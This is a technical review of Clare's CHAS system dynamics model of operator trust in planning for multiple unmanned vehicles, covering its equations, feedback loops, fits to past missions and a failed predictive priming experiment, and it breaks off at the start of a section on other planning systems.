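A feedback loop is a chain of causes that leads back to where it started. A link in the chain is positive if a rise in the cause raises the effect, and negative if it lowers the effect. According to Wang and Kosowski (2019) in *Modelling Human Attributes in Autonomous Systems Operations*, a loop with an odd number of negative links is balancing, which means it counteracts a change, and a loop with an even number is reinforcing, which means it amplifies one. A thermostat creates a balancing loop because a warmer room leads to less heating (a negative link), and less heating leads to a cooler room (a positive link).

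System dynamics models can also include quantities that are hard to measure, such as trust. Wang and Kosowski, who rebuilt CHAS and got similar outputs from it, repeat an old argument that leaving trust out is the same as setting its effect to zero, which is almost certainly wrong. But a guessed effect can also be wrong, so the model's reliability depends heavily on the evidence behind each equation.

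### How quickly the team covers the map

The map's 4,150 cells start in a stock of unsearched cells and flow into a stock of searched ones. The area coverage rate is the share of cells still unsearched, multiplied by the team's search speed:

C = (U ÷ N) × (A + H)

Here C is the coverage rate in new cells per second, U is the number of unsearched cells, and N is the total number of cells. A is the speed the automation achieves alone, and H is human value added, which can be negative. As the map fills up, U ÷ N falls and the search slows, because the vehicles spend more of their time over cells they have already visited.

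If the search speed stays constant at v = A + H, the equation has a simple solution:

share of the map covered after t seconds = 1 − exp(−v × t ÷ N)

where exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x. Clare estimated A from the 20-minute obedient mission. A speed of 2.9 cells per second fitted best. Over 1,200 seconds, that gives 1 − exp(−0.839), or 56.8%, and the measured figure was 56.2%.

Clare then fitted a separate speed for the weak group, all 60 missions and the strong group, and subtracted 2.9 from each to get human value added.

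| Missions | Fitted speed | Human value added | Coverage from the formula | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient operator | 2.9 | 0 | 56.8% | 56.2% |
| Weak group | 2.4 | −0.5 | 50.0% | – |
| All 60 missions | 3.6 | 0.7 | 64.7% | 61.7% |
| Strong group | 4.9 | 2.0 | 75.8% | 76.6% |

For the 60 missions combined, the formula overestimates final coverage by three percentage points, presumably because Clare fitted the speed to coverage throughout the mission, not just at the end. Matching only the final 61.7% would require a speed of 3.3 and cut the average operator's value added from 0.7 to 0.4. The contribution seems reasonably certain to be positive, but its size depends on the fitting method.

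The strong group searched 69% faster than the automation but covered only 36% more of the map, because a faster team runs out of new cells sooner.

The equation also makes an operator's help less valuable as the mission goes on. With half the map unsearched, a value added of 2.0 yields only one extra cell per second. In practice, the operator's help could become more valuable, because the last unsearched areas are often distant corners, where an operator's view of the whole map helps most.

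### From disappointment to distrust

In CHAS, the simulated operator watches the coverage rate, C, and notices changes late. Perceived performance, P, follows C through three successive 50-second delays, totaling 150 seconds. The operator has registered 12% of a sudden drop after one minute, 58% after two and a half minutes and 94% after five.

The operator also has an expected performance, E, which drifts towards what the operator perceives:

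change in E per second = (P − E) ÷ 190

The perceived performance gap, G, is the shortfall as a share of what the operator expected:

G = (E − P) ÷ E

An operator who expects 3.0 cells per second and perceives 2.4 has a gap of 20%. The gap determines the perceived automation capability, K, which is how good the operator thinks the planner is:

K = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(12 × (G − 0.13)))

This is an S-shaped curve. With no gap, K is 83%. It falls to 50% at a gap of 13%, 30% at a gap of 20% and 12% at a gap of 30%. (Clare's parameter list gives the midpoint as 13, in per cent, but the formula needs 0.13.)

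Trust, T, then moves towards K:

change in T per second = (K − T) ÷ trust change time

Trust changes slowly when the trust change time is long. For example, if trust starts at 83%, K drops to 30% and the trust change time is 300 seconds (an invented value), trust falls by about 10 percentage points in the first minute.

Gao, Clare and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust*, used the same equation in a simpler model of people supervising search-and-rescue robots. They gave the group that took manual control least often an initial trust of 95% and a trust change time of 5,400 seconds, and the group that took control most often 15% and 1,800 seconds. The trials lasted 1,500 seconds, so the first group's trust could move only about a quarter of the way to a new level of perceived capability. They chose these values to fit what the operators did, so they are not independent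 evidence of how much the operators trusted the robots.

### A simulated operator who starts out disappointed

The listed starting value for expected performance in CHAS is 9.8 cells per second, twice the strong group's speed. Clare estimated the model's starting conditions from experimental data, so this value is better read as a setting that makes the simulation behave like the missions than as what operators expected.

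At a steady search speed of 3.6, the gap starts at 63% and is still about 30% after six minutes. Perceived capability stays at or below about 12% throughout, even though the planner is working as it should.

The gap never closes completely, because the coverage rate keeps falling as the map fills and expectations lag behind it. Once the starting value has worn off, the equations give a nearly constant gap at a steady search speed:

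G ≈ 190 × v ÷ 4,150

That is 13% at a speed of 2.9, 16% at 3.6 and 22% at 4.9. The corresponding values of K are 49%, 40% and 24%. A team that searches faster is therefore trusted less, simply because it uses up the unsearched cells sooner.

Some real operators may react this way. But the OPS-USERS map shows which areas the vehicles have searched, and operators who see that most of the search is done would presumably expect the pace to slow. The model would avoid the problem if its operators compared the team's progress with a sensible forecast for that point in the mission.

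### From distrust to search tasks

An operator with less trust creates more search tasks. The search-task rate, S, counts tasks per two minutes:

S = Smin + (Smax − Smin) ÷ (1 + exp(a × (T − Tmid)))

Smin and Smax are the lowest and highest rates, Tmid is the level of trust halfway between them on the curve, and a sets how steep the curve is. Each search task leads to a fixed number of replans, q, so the replan rate is

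R = q × S

Clare based this link on the notice that encourages operators to replan after each new search task. The two rates correlated at 0.57 across the 60 missions. But q is about 0.9 for the strong group and 1.2 for the weak group.

In the model, replanning takes up the operator's time but does not improve coverage. All of the benefit comes from the search tasks, which count as soon as the operator creates them, without waiting for approval. A simulated operator who replanned less would therefore save time without reducing coverage. Clare lists this treatment of replanning among the things to fix.

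### From search tasks to human value added

Another S-shaped curve turns the search-task rate into a benefit, B, in cells per second:

B = −1 + 3 ÷ (1 + exp(−b × (S − S0)))

It runs from −1 to 2, with b setting its steepness and S0 its midpoint. Clare chose these limits partly so that the model would behave sensibly in extreme cases, since an unlimited negative effect could make the vehicles "unsearch" cells.

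The evidence for the curve is three pairs of averages: 2.38 search tasks and −0.5 cells per second for the weak group, 2.90 and 0.7 for all missions, and 4.42 and 2.0 for the strong group. A curve with four adjustable numbers can pass very close to almost any three points that rise like these. The groups also overlap, because the full set of 60 missions includes the weak and strong ones.

The curve also seems too steep for the number of search tasks alone to explain. Between the first two averages, the search-task rate rises by only about half a task per two minutes, or five tasks over the whole mission, yet operators go from slowing the search to speeding it up by a quarter. It is much more likely that operators who create slightly more tasks also place them better or get them approved sooner. Across the individual missions, search-task rate and coverage had a correlation of 0.45, so most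 of the variation in coverage came from other factors.

The low end of the curve contradicts the obedient mission, in which the operator created no search tasks and, by definition, had a value added of zero. The curve gives such an operator a value added of nearly −1, which would lower coverage from 57% to 42%. To reproduce the obedient mission, Clare switched off the rest of the model and set human value added to zero by hand. The curve may describe people who create two to four search tasks every two minutes, but designers can't use it to predict what would happen if operators stopped creating them.

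### How workload cuts the benefit

Utilization, W, adds the time spent on search tasks and replans to the share of time taken up by other jobs:

W = J + (S × time per search task + R × time per replan) ÷ 120

J is the share for the other jobs. For the 20-minute missions, Clare starts J at 30% and decreases it in a straight line. This line accounts for 72% of the variation in the measured averages but leaves out the brief rise after ten minutes.

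J is an input, so the simulated operator's actions cannot change it. A team that searches faster should find targets sooner and give its operator more of them to identify, but CHAS does not model this effect, so it probably underestimates how busy a successful operator becomes early in the mission.

Human value added is the benefit of the search tasks multiplied by an overload factor, L:

H = B × L

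L stays close to 1 until utilization reaches 70%, then drops steeply to 0 at 100%. Clare based this curve on the work of Rudolph and Repenning, who simulated how a build-up of interruptions can lead to disasters such as the Tenerife airliner collision. The common view that people perform best at moderate workload implies a single curve that rises and then falls. Clare splits that curve into two effects, with more search tasks raising B and overload lowering L, so that each link in the model is either always positive or always negative.

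These equations show why review time matters so much. Creating a search task takes about 2.8 seconds, but the replans that go with it bring the total to about 7 seconds for the strong group and 12 for the weak group, which reviewed plans more slowly. The table shows how many search tasks each group could create every two minutes before reaching 70% utilization.

| Time taken by other jobs | Weak group | Strong group |
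|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 45% | 2.5 | 4.4 |

When other jobs take 45% of an operator's time, as they did in the high-workload experiment, a weak performer reaches 70% busy time at about the rate where creating search tasks only begins to help. A strong performer can barely maintain their usual rate. Training operators to create more search tasks without speeding up their reviews could therefore worsen performance in a busy mission.

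When an operator's search tasks do harm, B is negative, and multiplying it by L has the odd effect of making overload reduce that harm. An operator with a B of −0.5 would help the team by becoming completely overwhelmed. In the model, overwhelmed operators keep creating search tasks at the same rate, so the reduction can't be explained by their intervening less. Clare acknowledges that bad interventions can continue to do damage under overload and that CHAS does not capture this.

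### What follows a drop in performance

The equations form three main feedback loops. The table gives the sign of each link.

| Loop | Links | Negative links | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Coverage rate → perceived performance (+) → gap (−) → perceived capability (−) → trust (+) → search tasks (−) → human value added (+) → coverage rate (+) | 3 | Balancing |
| Expectations | Coverage rate → perceived performance (+) → expected performance (+) → gap (+) → perceived capability (−) → trust (+) → search tasks (−) → human value added (+) → coverage rate (+) | 2 | Reinforcing |
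| Overload | Search tasks → utilization (+) → overload factor (−) → human value added (+) → coverage rate (+) → perceived performance (+) → gap (−) → perceived capability (−) → trust (+) → search tasks (−) | 4 | Reinforcing |

Suppose an operator expects and perceives 3.0 new cells per second, and perceived performance then drops to 2.4. The gap between expected and perceived performance grows to 20%, and perceived capability falls from 83% to 30%. As trust also falls, the operator creates more search tasks, which raises human value added and brings the coverage rate back up. The loss of trust is useful in this trust loop because an operator who trusted the planner completely would let the vehicles carry on as they were.

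Meanwhile, the operator gets used to the slower pace. If perceived performance stays at 2.4, expected performance falls to about 2.6 after 190 seconds. The gap between the two shrinks to 8% and perceived capability recovers to 63%, although the search has not improved. Trust starts to return, the operator creates fewer search tasks and the coverage rate falls again. If the operator does not fix a temporary problem in the first few minutes, the expectations loop makes it last.

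The operator takes about two and a half minutes to register most of a drop, so the delays leave little time to respond. In the model, faster feedback on coverage should help because the operator would react while expectations were still high.

The overload loop has no effect below 70% utilization. The table illustrates its effect above that level for a hypothetical operator who spends 45% of the time on other jobs and 9 seconds on each search task, including its replan. The calculation uses a benefit curve drawn through Clare's three averages and an overload factor that falls linearly from 1 at 70% utilization to 0 at 100%.

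| Search tasks per two minutes | Benefit before overload | Utilization | Overload factor | Human value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 68% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 75% | 0.83 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 83% | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 90% | 0.33 | 0.7 |

Going from three search tasks to four improves performance, even though it takes the operator's workload past 70%. Adding a fifth lowers performance because the benefit of more search tasks has levelled off and the extra work makes the operator's other decisions worse.

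The operator cannot tell that the peak has passed. As coverage slows, the gap widens and trust falls, so the operator adds more search tasks, as before. Six tasks contribute less than half as much as four, which gives the operator even more reason to blame the planner. Clare calls the start of this pattern a tipping point and describes what follows as a vicious cycle of working ever harder.

The cycle can end in two ways. The operator's other jobs usually take less time later in the mission, which lowers utilization. The operator can also get used to the slower pace, which closes the gap, so trust recovers and the operator creates fewer search tasks. Creating fewer search tasks makes performance worse below the peak, but above it, it eases the load on an overloaded operator. The expectations loop is therefore reinforcing only while extra search tasks still help, which a fixed sign on the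 link from search tasks to human value added doesn't show.

### The trust model that CHAS borrowed from

Clare adapted the trust equation from Gao and Lee's *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (2006). That paper models a different choice, whether to leave a process on automatic control or take over by hand.

The model begins with two separate operator beliefs, one about the automation's capability and one about the operator's own capability under manual control. At each step, if the operator can see how well the automation is working, the first belief moves part of the way towards the truth. How far it moves depends on how clearly the interface shows the automation's performance. If the operator cannot see that performance, the belief drifts back towards its starting value.

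Trust follows the belief about the automation, with some random variation:

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × belief + noise

Self-confidence follows the belief about manual control in the same way. The operator's preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence, and the operator changes control mode only when that preference crosses a threshold. Gao and Lee set the threshold at 0.27 for one condition. If self-confidence stays at 0.5, the operator switches to manual control when trust falls below 0.23, switches back to automation when trust rises above 0.77, and otherwise keeps the current mode.

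Gao and Lee found the same stickiness in data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant, in which faults affected either the automatic or the manual controls. Within a four-minute trial, participants tended to use automatic control all the time or not at all. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in their reliance on automation across the four conditions. Gao and Lee had chosen some of the model's settings by searching for a good fit to the same data, so the result is better evidence that the model can describe reliance than that it can predict it.

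CHAS uses the same trust equation without the noise. With time steps of one second, s equals 1 divided by the trust change time, so a larger s means a shorter trust change time and faster changes in trust.

Most of the rest of the model is different. OPS-USERS operators cannot take manual control, so Clare dropped self-confidence and the threshold. Trust now affects how often the operator intervenes instead of whether the automation is on. These changes suit the system, although operators' confidence in their own judgement could still influence how many search tasks they create.

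The more questionable change is that trust in CHAS responds to the performance of the whole team, including the operator, rather than to the operator's belief about the automation itself, as in Gao and Lee's model. An operator who sends vehicles to the wrong places slows the search, sees a gap and loses trust in the planner, even though the planner worked correctly.

An earlier version of CHAS estimated the planner's perceived capability separately, using the number of tasks left unassigned, because participants had complained about unassigned tasks. Clare removed this part after finding that the model fitted coverage, utilization, search tasks and replans just as well without it. The resulting model is simpler but cannot distinguish operators who blame the planner from those who blame themselves.

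Unlike CHAS, Gao and Lee's model also accounts for how trust can stay low when people can judge the automation only while using it. Those who switch to manual control after a fault never see it recover. The problem is milder in OPS-USERS because the planner is always working, but an operator who intervenes constantly still never sees what it would have done alone.

### Was it trust that Clare measured?

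Clare used satisfaction ratings to measure trust in the planner, because nobody had asked the operators in the 60 missions how much they trusted it. Clare divided each rating by five to get a percentage, so the lowest possible rating, 1, counts as 20% trust. Nobody gave a 5, so the highest value in the data is 80%.

Satisfaction and trust overlap, but they are not the same. An operator may dislike a plan that leaves out a search and still trust that it was the best available. Another may be pleased with every plan because they never looked closely enough to find fault. This second operator seems to trust too much, and satisfaction might even be a good measure of that. But operators rate their satisfaction only once, at the end of the mission, while CHAS calculates trust for every moment.

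Clare notes that correlation does not imply causation, but argues that knowing how people use the system can justify treating some correlations as causal. The argument is good for replanning after a search task, because the system prompts operators to replan. It is weaker for trust, because rejected search tasks may themselves lower satisfaction. A skilled operator might also both notice the planner's faults and create more search tasks, without either causing the other.

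The chain from trust to coverage is weak even if every link is causal. If trust affected coverage only through search tasks, and the relationships were roughly linear, the correlations of −0.39 between satisfaction and search tasks and 0.45 between search tasks and coverage would multiply to about −0.18. Trust would then account for around 3% of the variation in coverage between missions. CHAS can still reproduce the large difference between the strong and weak groups, because a designer can give each group its own starting trust, review time and other settings. Wang and Kosowski warn that the parameters of its curves are specific to the experiments that produced them.

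A direct test would randomly assign people to treatments that change their trust before a mission, then measure whether their search tasks and coverage also change. Random assignment would separate the effect of trust from that of skill.

### The interventions that Clare left out

Clare's original model also included what-if assignments and changes to the objective function. Clare removed both because the strong and weak groups did not differ significantly in either. The difference was far from significant for changes to the objective function (p = 0.76), but only just missed the usual threshold for what-if assignments (p = 0.06). Because the comparison covered fewer than 40 missions, this near miss is weak evidence that what-if assignments are irrelevant.

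Coverage may also be the wrong measure for judging what-if assignments and changes of objective. A what-if assignment can get a high-priority target tracked, and a change of objective can stop the planner from proposing attacks that the rules forbid. Neither has to increase the area searched. Clare chose coverage because it changes smoothly, operators can see it on the map, and operators had clearly improved it in earlier work. These are good reasons for a modeller, but the choice means that a designer who wants to improve the comparison screen's what-if function can adjust only the time each replan takes in CHAS.

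## Testing the model: fit to past data and an experiment on priming trust

Clare first adjusted CHAS until its output resembled missions people had already completed, then used it to predict the results of an experiment that had not yet taken place. The prediction is a much harder test because a modeller cannot adjust the settings to match results that do not exist yet.

### Fitting three sets of past missions

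The first test used data from the 60 missions Clare had built the model on. For each group of missions, software searched for the best-fitting values of six settings, including the operator's starting trust and how fast it changed. Three more settings came directly from the group's records. The model's curves also came from the same 60 missions.

The second data set came from the high-workload experiment, with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds. Clare made the replan rate an input because the prompts now came at fixed intervals. Clare describes changing only the automation's search speed (from 2.9 to 30 cells per second) and the time taken by other jobs, but the parameter lists show that seven of the numbers defining the model's curves also changed.

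The third came from a different system, in which pairs of people watched over 24 simulated robots searching a building for 34 victims. The robots followed an automated plan unless a person took one over and drove it. In the model, Clare replaced map cells with victims and search tasks with takeovers, removed replanning, and estimated workload from the number of takeovers. The model represented one member of each pair, with half the victims to find.

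The table gives R², the share of the variation over time that the simulation reproduced. A value of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Missions | Area covered or victims found | Utilization | Search tasks or takeovers | Replans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all 60 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Original, weak group | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Original, strong group | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
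| High workload, 30-second prompts | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| High workload, 45-second prompts | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Robots, few takeovers | 0.99 | – | 0.23 | – |
| Robots, medium | 0.99 | – | 0.96 | – |
| Robots, many takeovers | 1.00 | – | 0.80 | – |

CHAS reproduces replanning least accurately. Clare attributes this to the fixed ratio between replans and search tasks. In the high-workload version, the replan rate was constant, so it could not follow any changes.

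The figures for area coverage are weak evidence for the model, even though they look excellent. Coverage can only rise, and it rises more slowly as the map fills, so almost any simulated search produces a curve of the right shape. If R² here is a squared correlation, as the other error figures suggest, it also doesn't measure whether the simulated curve is too high or too low. For example, the model's coverage curves for search speeds of 2.9 and 4.9 cells per second end 19 percentage points apart, but the R² between them is above 0.99.

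The typical error, a more useful measure, was 4 to 5 percentage points of coverage in the original missions and 7 to 9 in the high-workload ones, where coverage also rose much faster.

### Several explanations for the same missions

The model has so many adjustable settings that it could fit the data well even if their values were wrong. The table gives four of the values the software chose for the original missions.

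| Setting | Weak group | All 60 missions | Strong group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting trust | 91% | 88% | 26% |
| Trust change time | 445 s | 410 s | 60 s |
| Expected performance at the start, cells per second | 4.0 | 9.8 | 6.25 |
| Delay in noticing changes | 220 s | 150 s | 210 s |

When the model is fitted to all 60 missions, its simulated operator starts with higher expectations and notices changes sooner than when it is fitted to either group alone, even though the 60 missions include both groups. Clare concludes that strong performers were quicker to perceive how the system was doing. But the delay fitted to strong performers is only ten seconds shorter than the weak performers' delay, and a minute longer than the delay fitted to all the missions.

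The robot missions have the same problem. In CHAS, all three groups start with 80% trust, and their behaviour is explained by how fast that trust changed. Gao, Clare and colleagues, apparently modelling the same experiment, gave their groups starting levels as far apart as 15% and 95%. Both sets of values came from fitting the operators' behaviour, so the fit can't show which explanation is correct.

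Clare also fitted each of the 60 missions separately, allowing up to nine settings to vary each time. The average R² for coverage was 0.97, but the simulated final coverage accounted for only 54% of the variation in real final coverage across missions.

### Was overload ever tested?

These fits provide little support for the overload loop, in which an operator with too much to do becomes less effective. In the original missions, simulated utilization averaged 41% and never passed 70%, so the loop had almost no effect.

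Clare cites the high-workload missions as evidence for the model's overload effect, because operators with more frequent prompts intervened more and performed no better. But in the settings for that test, the operator could raise the automated speed of 30 cells per second by at most 2, or lower it by at most 1. With those limits, the coverage equation gives between 98.5% and 99.0% of the map covered after ten minutes, whatever the operator did. The model could not have produced a noticeable difference between the two groups, with or without overload.

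The robot missions are slightly better evidence. People with the highest rate of robot takeovers found no more victims than the middle group, and they reported more time pressure. Overload could explain this, but so could the benefit of takeovers levelling off at high rates, as it does in the curve Clare estimated from the same data.

Comparing CHAS with a rival model is more informative than another R². Nehme's earlier simulation treats the operator as someone working through a queue of jobs and does not model trust. Clare ran both models on the high-workload missions. Nehme's model predicted average utilization better with 30-second prompts, and both were slightly off with 45-second prompts. Modelling trust did not help to predict workload here, though it may be worthwhile for other reasons.

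### Three predictions made in advance

For the new experiment, Clare recruited 48 students and researchers at MIT, aged 18 to 32. Five had military experience. After the usual training, each participant completed two 20-minute missions with changing rules of engagement. Every two minutes, a small window appeared in which they rated the system's performance, the performance they expected and their trust in the planner, each from 1 to 7. Nobody had collected such ratings during OPS-USERS missions before.

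The experiment tried to change three things in the model: trust at the start, expectations, and the delay before operators notice a change.

To change starting trust, Clare used priming, which means exposing people to something beforehand that may influence how they think or act. A third of the participants read favourable comments from earlier users, a third read complaints, and the rest read nothing. The complaints included the remark about having to trick the planner into doing things.

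A graph of area coverage replaced the usual graph of plan scores to change participants' expectations. It compared each participant's coverage with a reference line, which ended at 53% for half the participants and 77% for the others. During training, participants were told that the line was the average for previous users, but it was really the average for either the weak or the strong group.

To change the delay, the graph showed the participant's own coverage two minutes late in one of the two missions.

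CHAS predicted that lower trust and higher expectations would both lead operators to create more search tasks and cover more of the map. It predicted that late feedback would reduce coverage.

| Condition | Predicted coverage | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Read complaints | 68.6% | 62.9% |
| Read nothing | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Read favourable comments | 60.3% | 62.4% |
| Low reference line | 62.7% | 62.8% |
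| High reference line | 67.5% | 63.2% |
| No delay | 66.1% | 60.8% |
| Two-minute delay | 63.1% | 65.1% |

Clare found no significant difference in coverage for any of the three changes. CHAS got the overall level about right, since the average was 63.0%. But predicting 62.7% for every condition would have missed by an average of 0.9 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for the model's predictions.

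### Why the predictions failed

The prediction seems to have failed both because the model is wrong and because the experiment did not change what it was meant to change.

The favourable comments raised pre-mission trust ratings by 14% compared with reading nothing, but the complaints did not lower them significantly. The gap in trust between the two primed groups was about half what Clare had assumed, so CHAS should have predicted a smaller difference in coverage. Given the spread of scores, a true difference as large as the predicted 8.3 points is unlikely, but one of 4 or 5 points is possible.

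Reading complaints may also have worsened operators' performance. Operators attacked a target by mistake or against the rules in 14 of the 96 missions, and operators who had read complaints ran 11 of those missions. That group took longer than the favourable group to answer two of the chat questions. Clare suggests that these operators had less attention to spare and missed or misunderstood the rules, although their utilization was not significantly higher.

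The high reference line was supposed to make people expect more, but those who saw it rated both the system's performance and their expectations lower than people with the low line did. Their confidence was 30% lower, and 79% of them wrote about pressure or frustration, compared with 13% of the other group. One kept changing plans in the hope of catching up with the line, and another gave up on the graph.

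Clare then reran CHAS with expectations raised by 13% instead of 56%, and its output matched the known results. This was again a fit to existing data, and it is questionable because the 13% came from a nonsignificant difference in the gap between expected and perceived performance, while expectations themselves had gone down.

Coverage was 4.3 points higher with the delay than without it, the opposite of the prediction. Judging by the averages and spreads, chance would not often produce a gap that large. But in Clare's own test, which also adjusted for a questionnaire about how people manage their learning, the difference was not significant (p = 0.49).

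Late information probably did not help people search. The missions with the delay also had worse tracking (86% of the time, compared with 90%), which would have left the vehicles more time to search. Each participant's two missions used different scenarios, and if one scenario always came with the delay, the scenario could explain both differences. Participants could also see on the map which areas the vehicles had searched recently, so they lost little information when the graph was late.

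The ratings during the missions support part of the model. Expectations stayed above perceived performance, and trust fell as the gap between them grew. But this gap started small and reached about 10%, whereas in the simulation of the 60 missions it starts large and shrinks as the operator gets used to the slower pace. Percentages from a seven-point scale aren't directly comparable with cells per second, but the two gaps should still change in the same direction.

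### The result for video-game players

One comparison did come close to the prediction. Among the 18 participants who played video games at least weekly, the five who read complaints covered 66.0% of the map, about 10% more than the 59.6% covered by the six who read favourable comments. CHAS had predicted 68.6% and 60.3%.

The gamers who read complaints created more search tasks and replanned more often than those who read favourable comments, without being significantly busier. The strong performers in the 60 missions had worked in much the same way. Clare suggests that gamers tend to trust the planner too much, since they started with higher trust ratings than other participants, and that the complaints lowered their trust to a more suitable level.

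This explanation is plausible, but none of the five hypotheses set out before the experiment involved video games. Clare examined gamers separately afterwards, because their utilization turned out to be lower and more of them had ended up with the low reference line.

The difference also missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.086), even though the test treated each person's two missions as if they came from different people. A narrower comparison, limited to gamers with the low line, gave p = 0.046 but had only four people in each group.

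Gamers did better after reading complaints but the full sample did not, so the non-gamers must have done slightly worse. The published averages imply that the 30 non-gamers covered about 61.5% after complaints and 64.1% after favourable comments. Clare found no significant effect of priming on their coverage, and there is little reason to think there was one. The reversal mostly shows how much small groups can differ by chance. CHAS had made the same prediction for everyone, so a match in one group chosen afterwards does not confirm that prediction.

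The abstracts could easily give readers a different impression. Clare, Cummings and Repenning published the experiment in 2015 as *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. Its abstract gives the 10% result and concludes that priming had a substantial impact on performance, but doesn't mention that priming had no effect on coverage in the full sample. The abstract of Clare's thesis similarly describes the model's predictions as validated.

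The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, suggests identifying recruits who trust automation too much or too little and adding suitable priming to their training. That seems premature, because the evidence for giving recruits a page of complaints is a difference between five people and six, and most of the mistaken attacks came from people who had read those complaints.

### When distrust helps and when it hurts

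In the fixed-interval experiment, Cummings and colleagues found that operators who ignored the planner's prompts did worse. That seems to support trusting the planner more, while the gamer result supports the opposite.

CHAS shows one way both could be true. When Clare varied the simulated operator's starting trust from 0 to 100%, coverage was highest at about 25% to 50%. Below that range, operators created so many search tasks that they became overloaded, and above it, they left the planner's mistakes uncorrected. However, the drop at low trust depends on the overload loop, which the earlier tests barely tested.

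A simpler explanation is that the two experiments measured different behaviour, because ignoring the prompts is not the same as doubting the plans. On this view, distrust helps when it leads to well-placed search tasks and the operator has time for them. It hurts when it leads to repeated replanning without new tasks, or when it distracts the operator from the rules of engagement. Gamers might benefit more than others because they were quicker with the interface.

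This explanation fits both findings, but neither is strong enough to confirm it, because one is a correlation and the other is a comparison chosen after the results were known. A better experiment would recruit equal numbers of gamers and non-gamers, randomly assign each kind of priming within both groups, and include quiet and busy missions. If the explanation is right, priming with complaints should help fast operators in quiet missions and harm slow operators in busy ones. The researchers would need to write down that prediction before running the experiment.

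### Later models of trust

CHAS assumes that an operator loses and regains trust at the same pace. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) tests whether people differ in this respect. In a study with 51 participants, the researchers modelled how a supervisor's trust in one autonomous robotic system responded to status updates and the supervisor's own interventions. They fitted a model to each person, one to the whole population and three to clusters of similar people.

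Most people (59.2%) responded to the system's performance in a way the paper calls ambivalent, while 32.6% were pessimistic and 8.2% optimistic. These percentages correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people, or 49 in all, so two participants seem to be missing from the count. The paper links the three types to symmetric and asymmetric changes in trust. Presumably, pessimists lose trust more readily than they regain it. If a third of operators do this, they would stay wary of a planner long after its performance had recovered, and CHAS would predict that their trust returns sooner than it does.

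The population and cluster models could also predict the trust of someone the researchers have never tested, whereas Clare had to refit CHAS for each group. The researchers plan to have the robotic system estimate its supervisor's trust and adjust its behaviour to guide that trust to a suitable level. This would be risky in a planner if the plans that reassured operators were not also good plans. The study involved only one system, so it did not test how people replan for a team of vehicles.

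Wang, Shi and colleagues model mutual trust between one person and several agents working together. A person's trust in an agent affects whether they use it, and a corresponding quantity in the agent affects how readily it follows the person's commands. The researchers derive conditions under which the person and the agents can complete their joint work on schedule without too much or too little trust.

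Such a model could help decide which vehicle needs the operator's attention next. An OPS-USERS operator must instead decide whether a new set of tasks for the whole team is better than the current one. CHAS doesn't model that decision either, because it simulates how often operators replan but not which proposals they accept.

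## Flight tests and other planning systems: how far the findings carry over

Operators using the OPS-USERS simulator did not have to deal with broken aircraft or faulty sensors. Clare notes that the same displays have also been used to control small real air and ground vehicles, so outdoor flights can test the effects of what the simulator left out.

### Fourteen trials outdoors

In *Flight testing a heterogeneous multi-UAV system with human supervision* (2012), an operator supervised three quadrotors (small four-rotor helicopters) and one fixed-wing aircraft that supported an uncrewed cargo aircraft on a resupply mission. As in the simulator, the operator managed the tasks and CBBA assigned them. The team met its objectives in 13 of 14 trials.

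That is a good record for a small team outdoors, but with only fourteen trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about two-thirds to nearly 100%. A success count also can't separate the operator's contribution from the planner's, and helping with a resupply flight is a different job from searching for hidden targets. The trials therefore provide little evidence for or against the simulator findings on area coverage, prompt rates and trust.

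The flights are more informative about the planner's assumptions. Systems failed or degraded in ways common in field testing, and the researchers credit the team's robustness mainly to tools for monitoring and managing the aircraft's health. *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Macbeth and Cummings, 2012) also uses outdoor flights to examine how vehicle failures and environmental uncertainty affect a scheduling system shared between a person and a computer.

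A failure creates a decision that the simulated operators never faced. If aircraft B broke down before take-off in the original coastal example, A could carry out only two of the three approved tasks. The auction would assign it the lighthouse and the harbour, for 110 points instead of 195, and the bridge would go unvisited. The aircraft can make this change without asking the operator, since all the tasks are already approved. The operator then has to notice that the bridge was dropped and decide whether it matters more than the harbour.

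The flights also produced churn, with aircraft switching back and forth between paths as well as tasks. The researchers link this to the uncertainties of operating outdoors. The bonus that Bertuccelli and colleagues proposed for keeping a task would solve only part of the problem, because an aircraft can keep its task and still change routes repeatedly. The operator's approval doesn't prevent either kind of churn, because it covers only the list of tasks.

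Noisy measurements could also trigger unnecessary replan prompts. If two plans are equally good but each score can be wrong by 3%, one could appear about 6% better than the other (103 ÷ 97). That would trigger a prompt at the 5% threshold but not at the 10% threshold. A designer who chose the 5% threshold in a simulator might find that the button flashes much more often outdoors, for plans that are no better.

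The OPS-USERS search map sets the probability of a target in a fully searched cell to zero, even though an imperfect sensor can miss a target. If a sensor misses one target in ten, a cell that started at 20% should still have a probability of about 2.4% after a full search. The difference is small for one cell, but a missed target would disappear from the planner's map until the assumed movement of targets spread some probability back into the cell. An operator who knows that a camera works badly over trees would have good reason to request a second search.

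A year after the two flight-test papers, Clare still listed vehicle failures, communication delays and safety policies as needing intensive investigation before real-world use. Even if every message eventually arrives, a ten-second delay means that an aircraft flying at 15 metres a second is 150 metres from where the operator's map shows it, and that the ground station forecasts its bids from the wrong position.

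### Three other ways to share a plan

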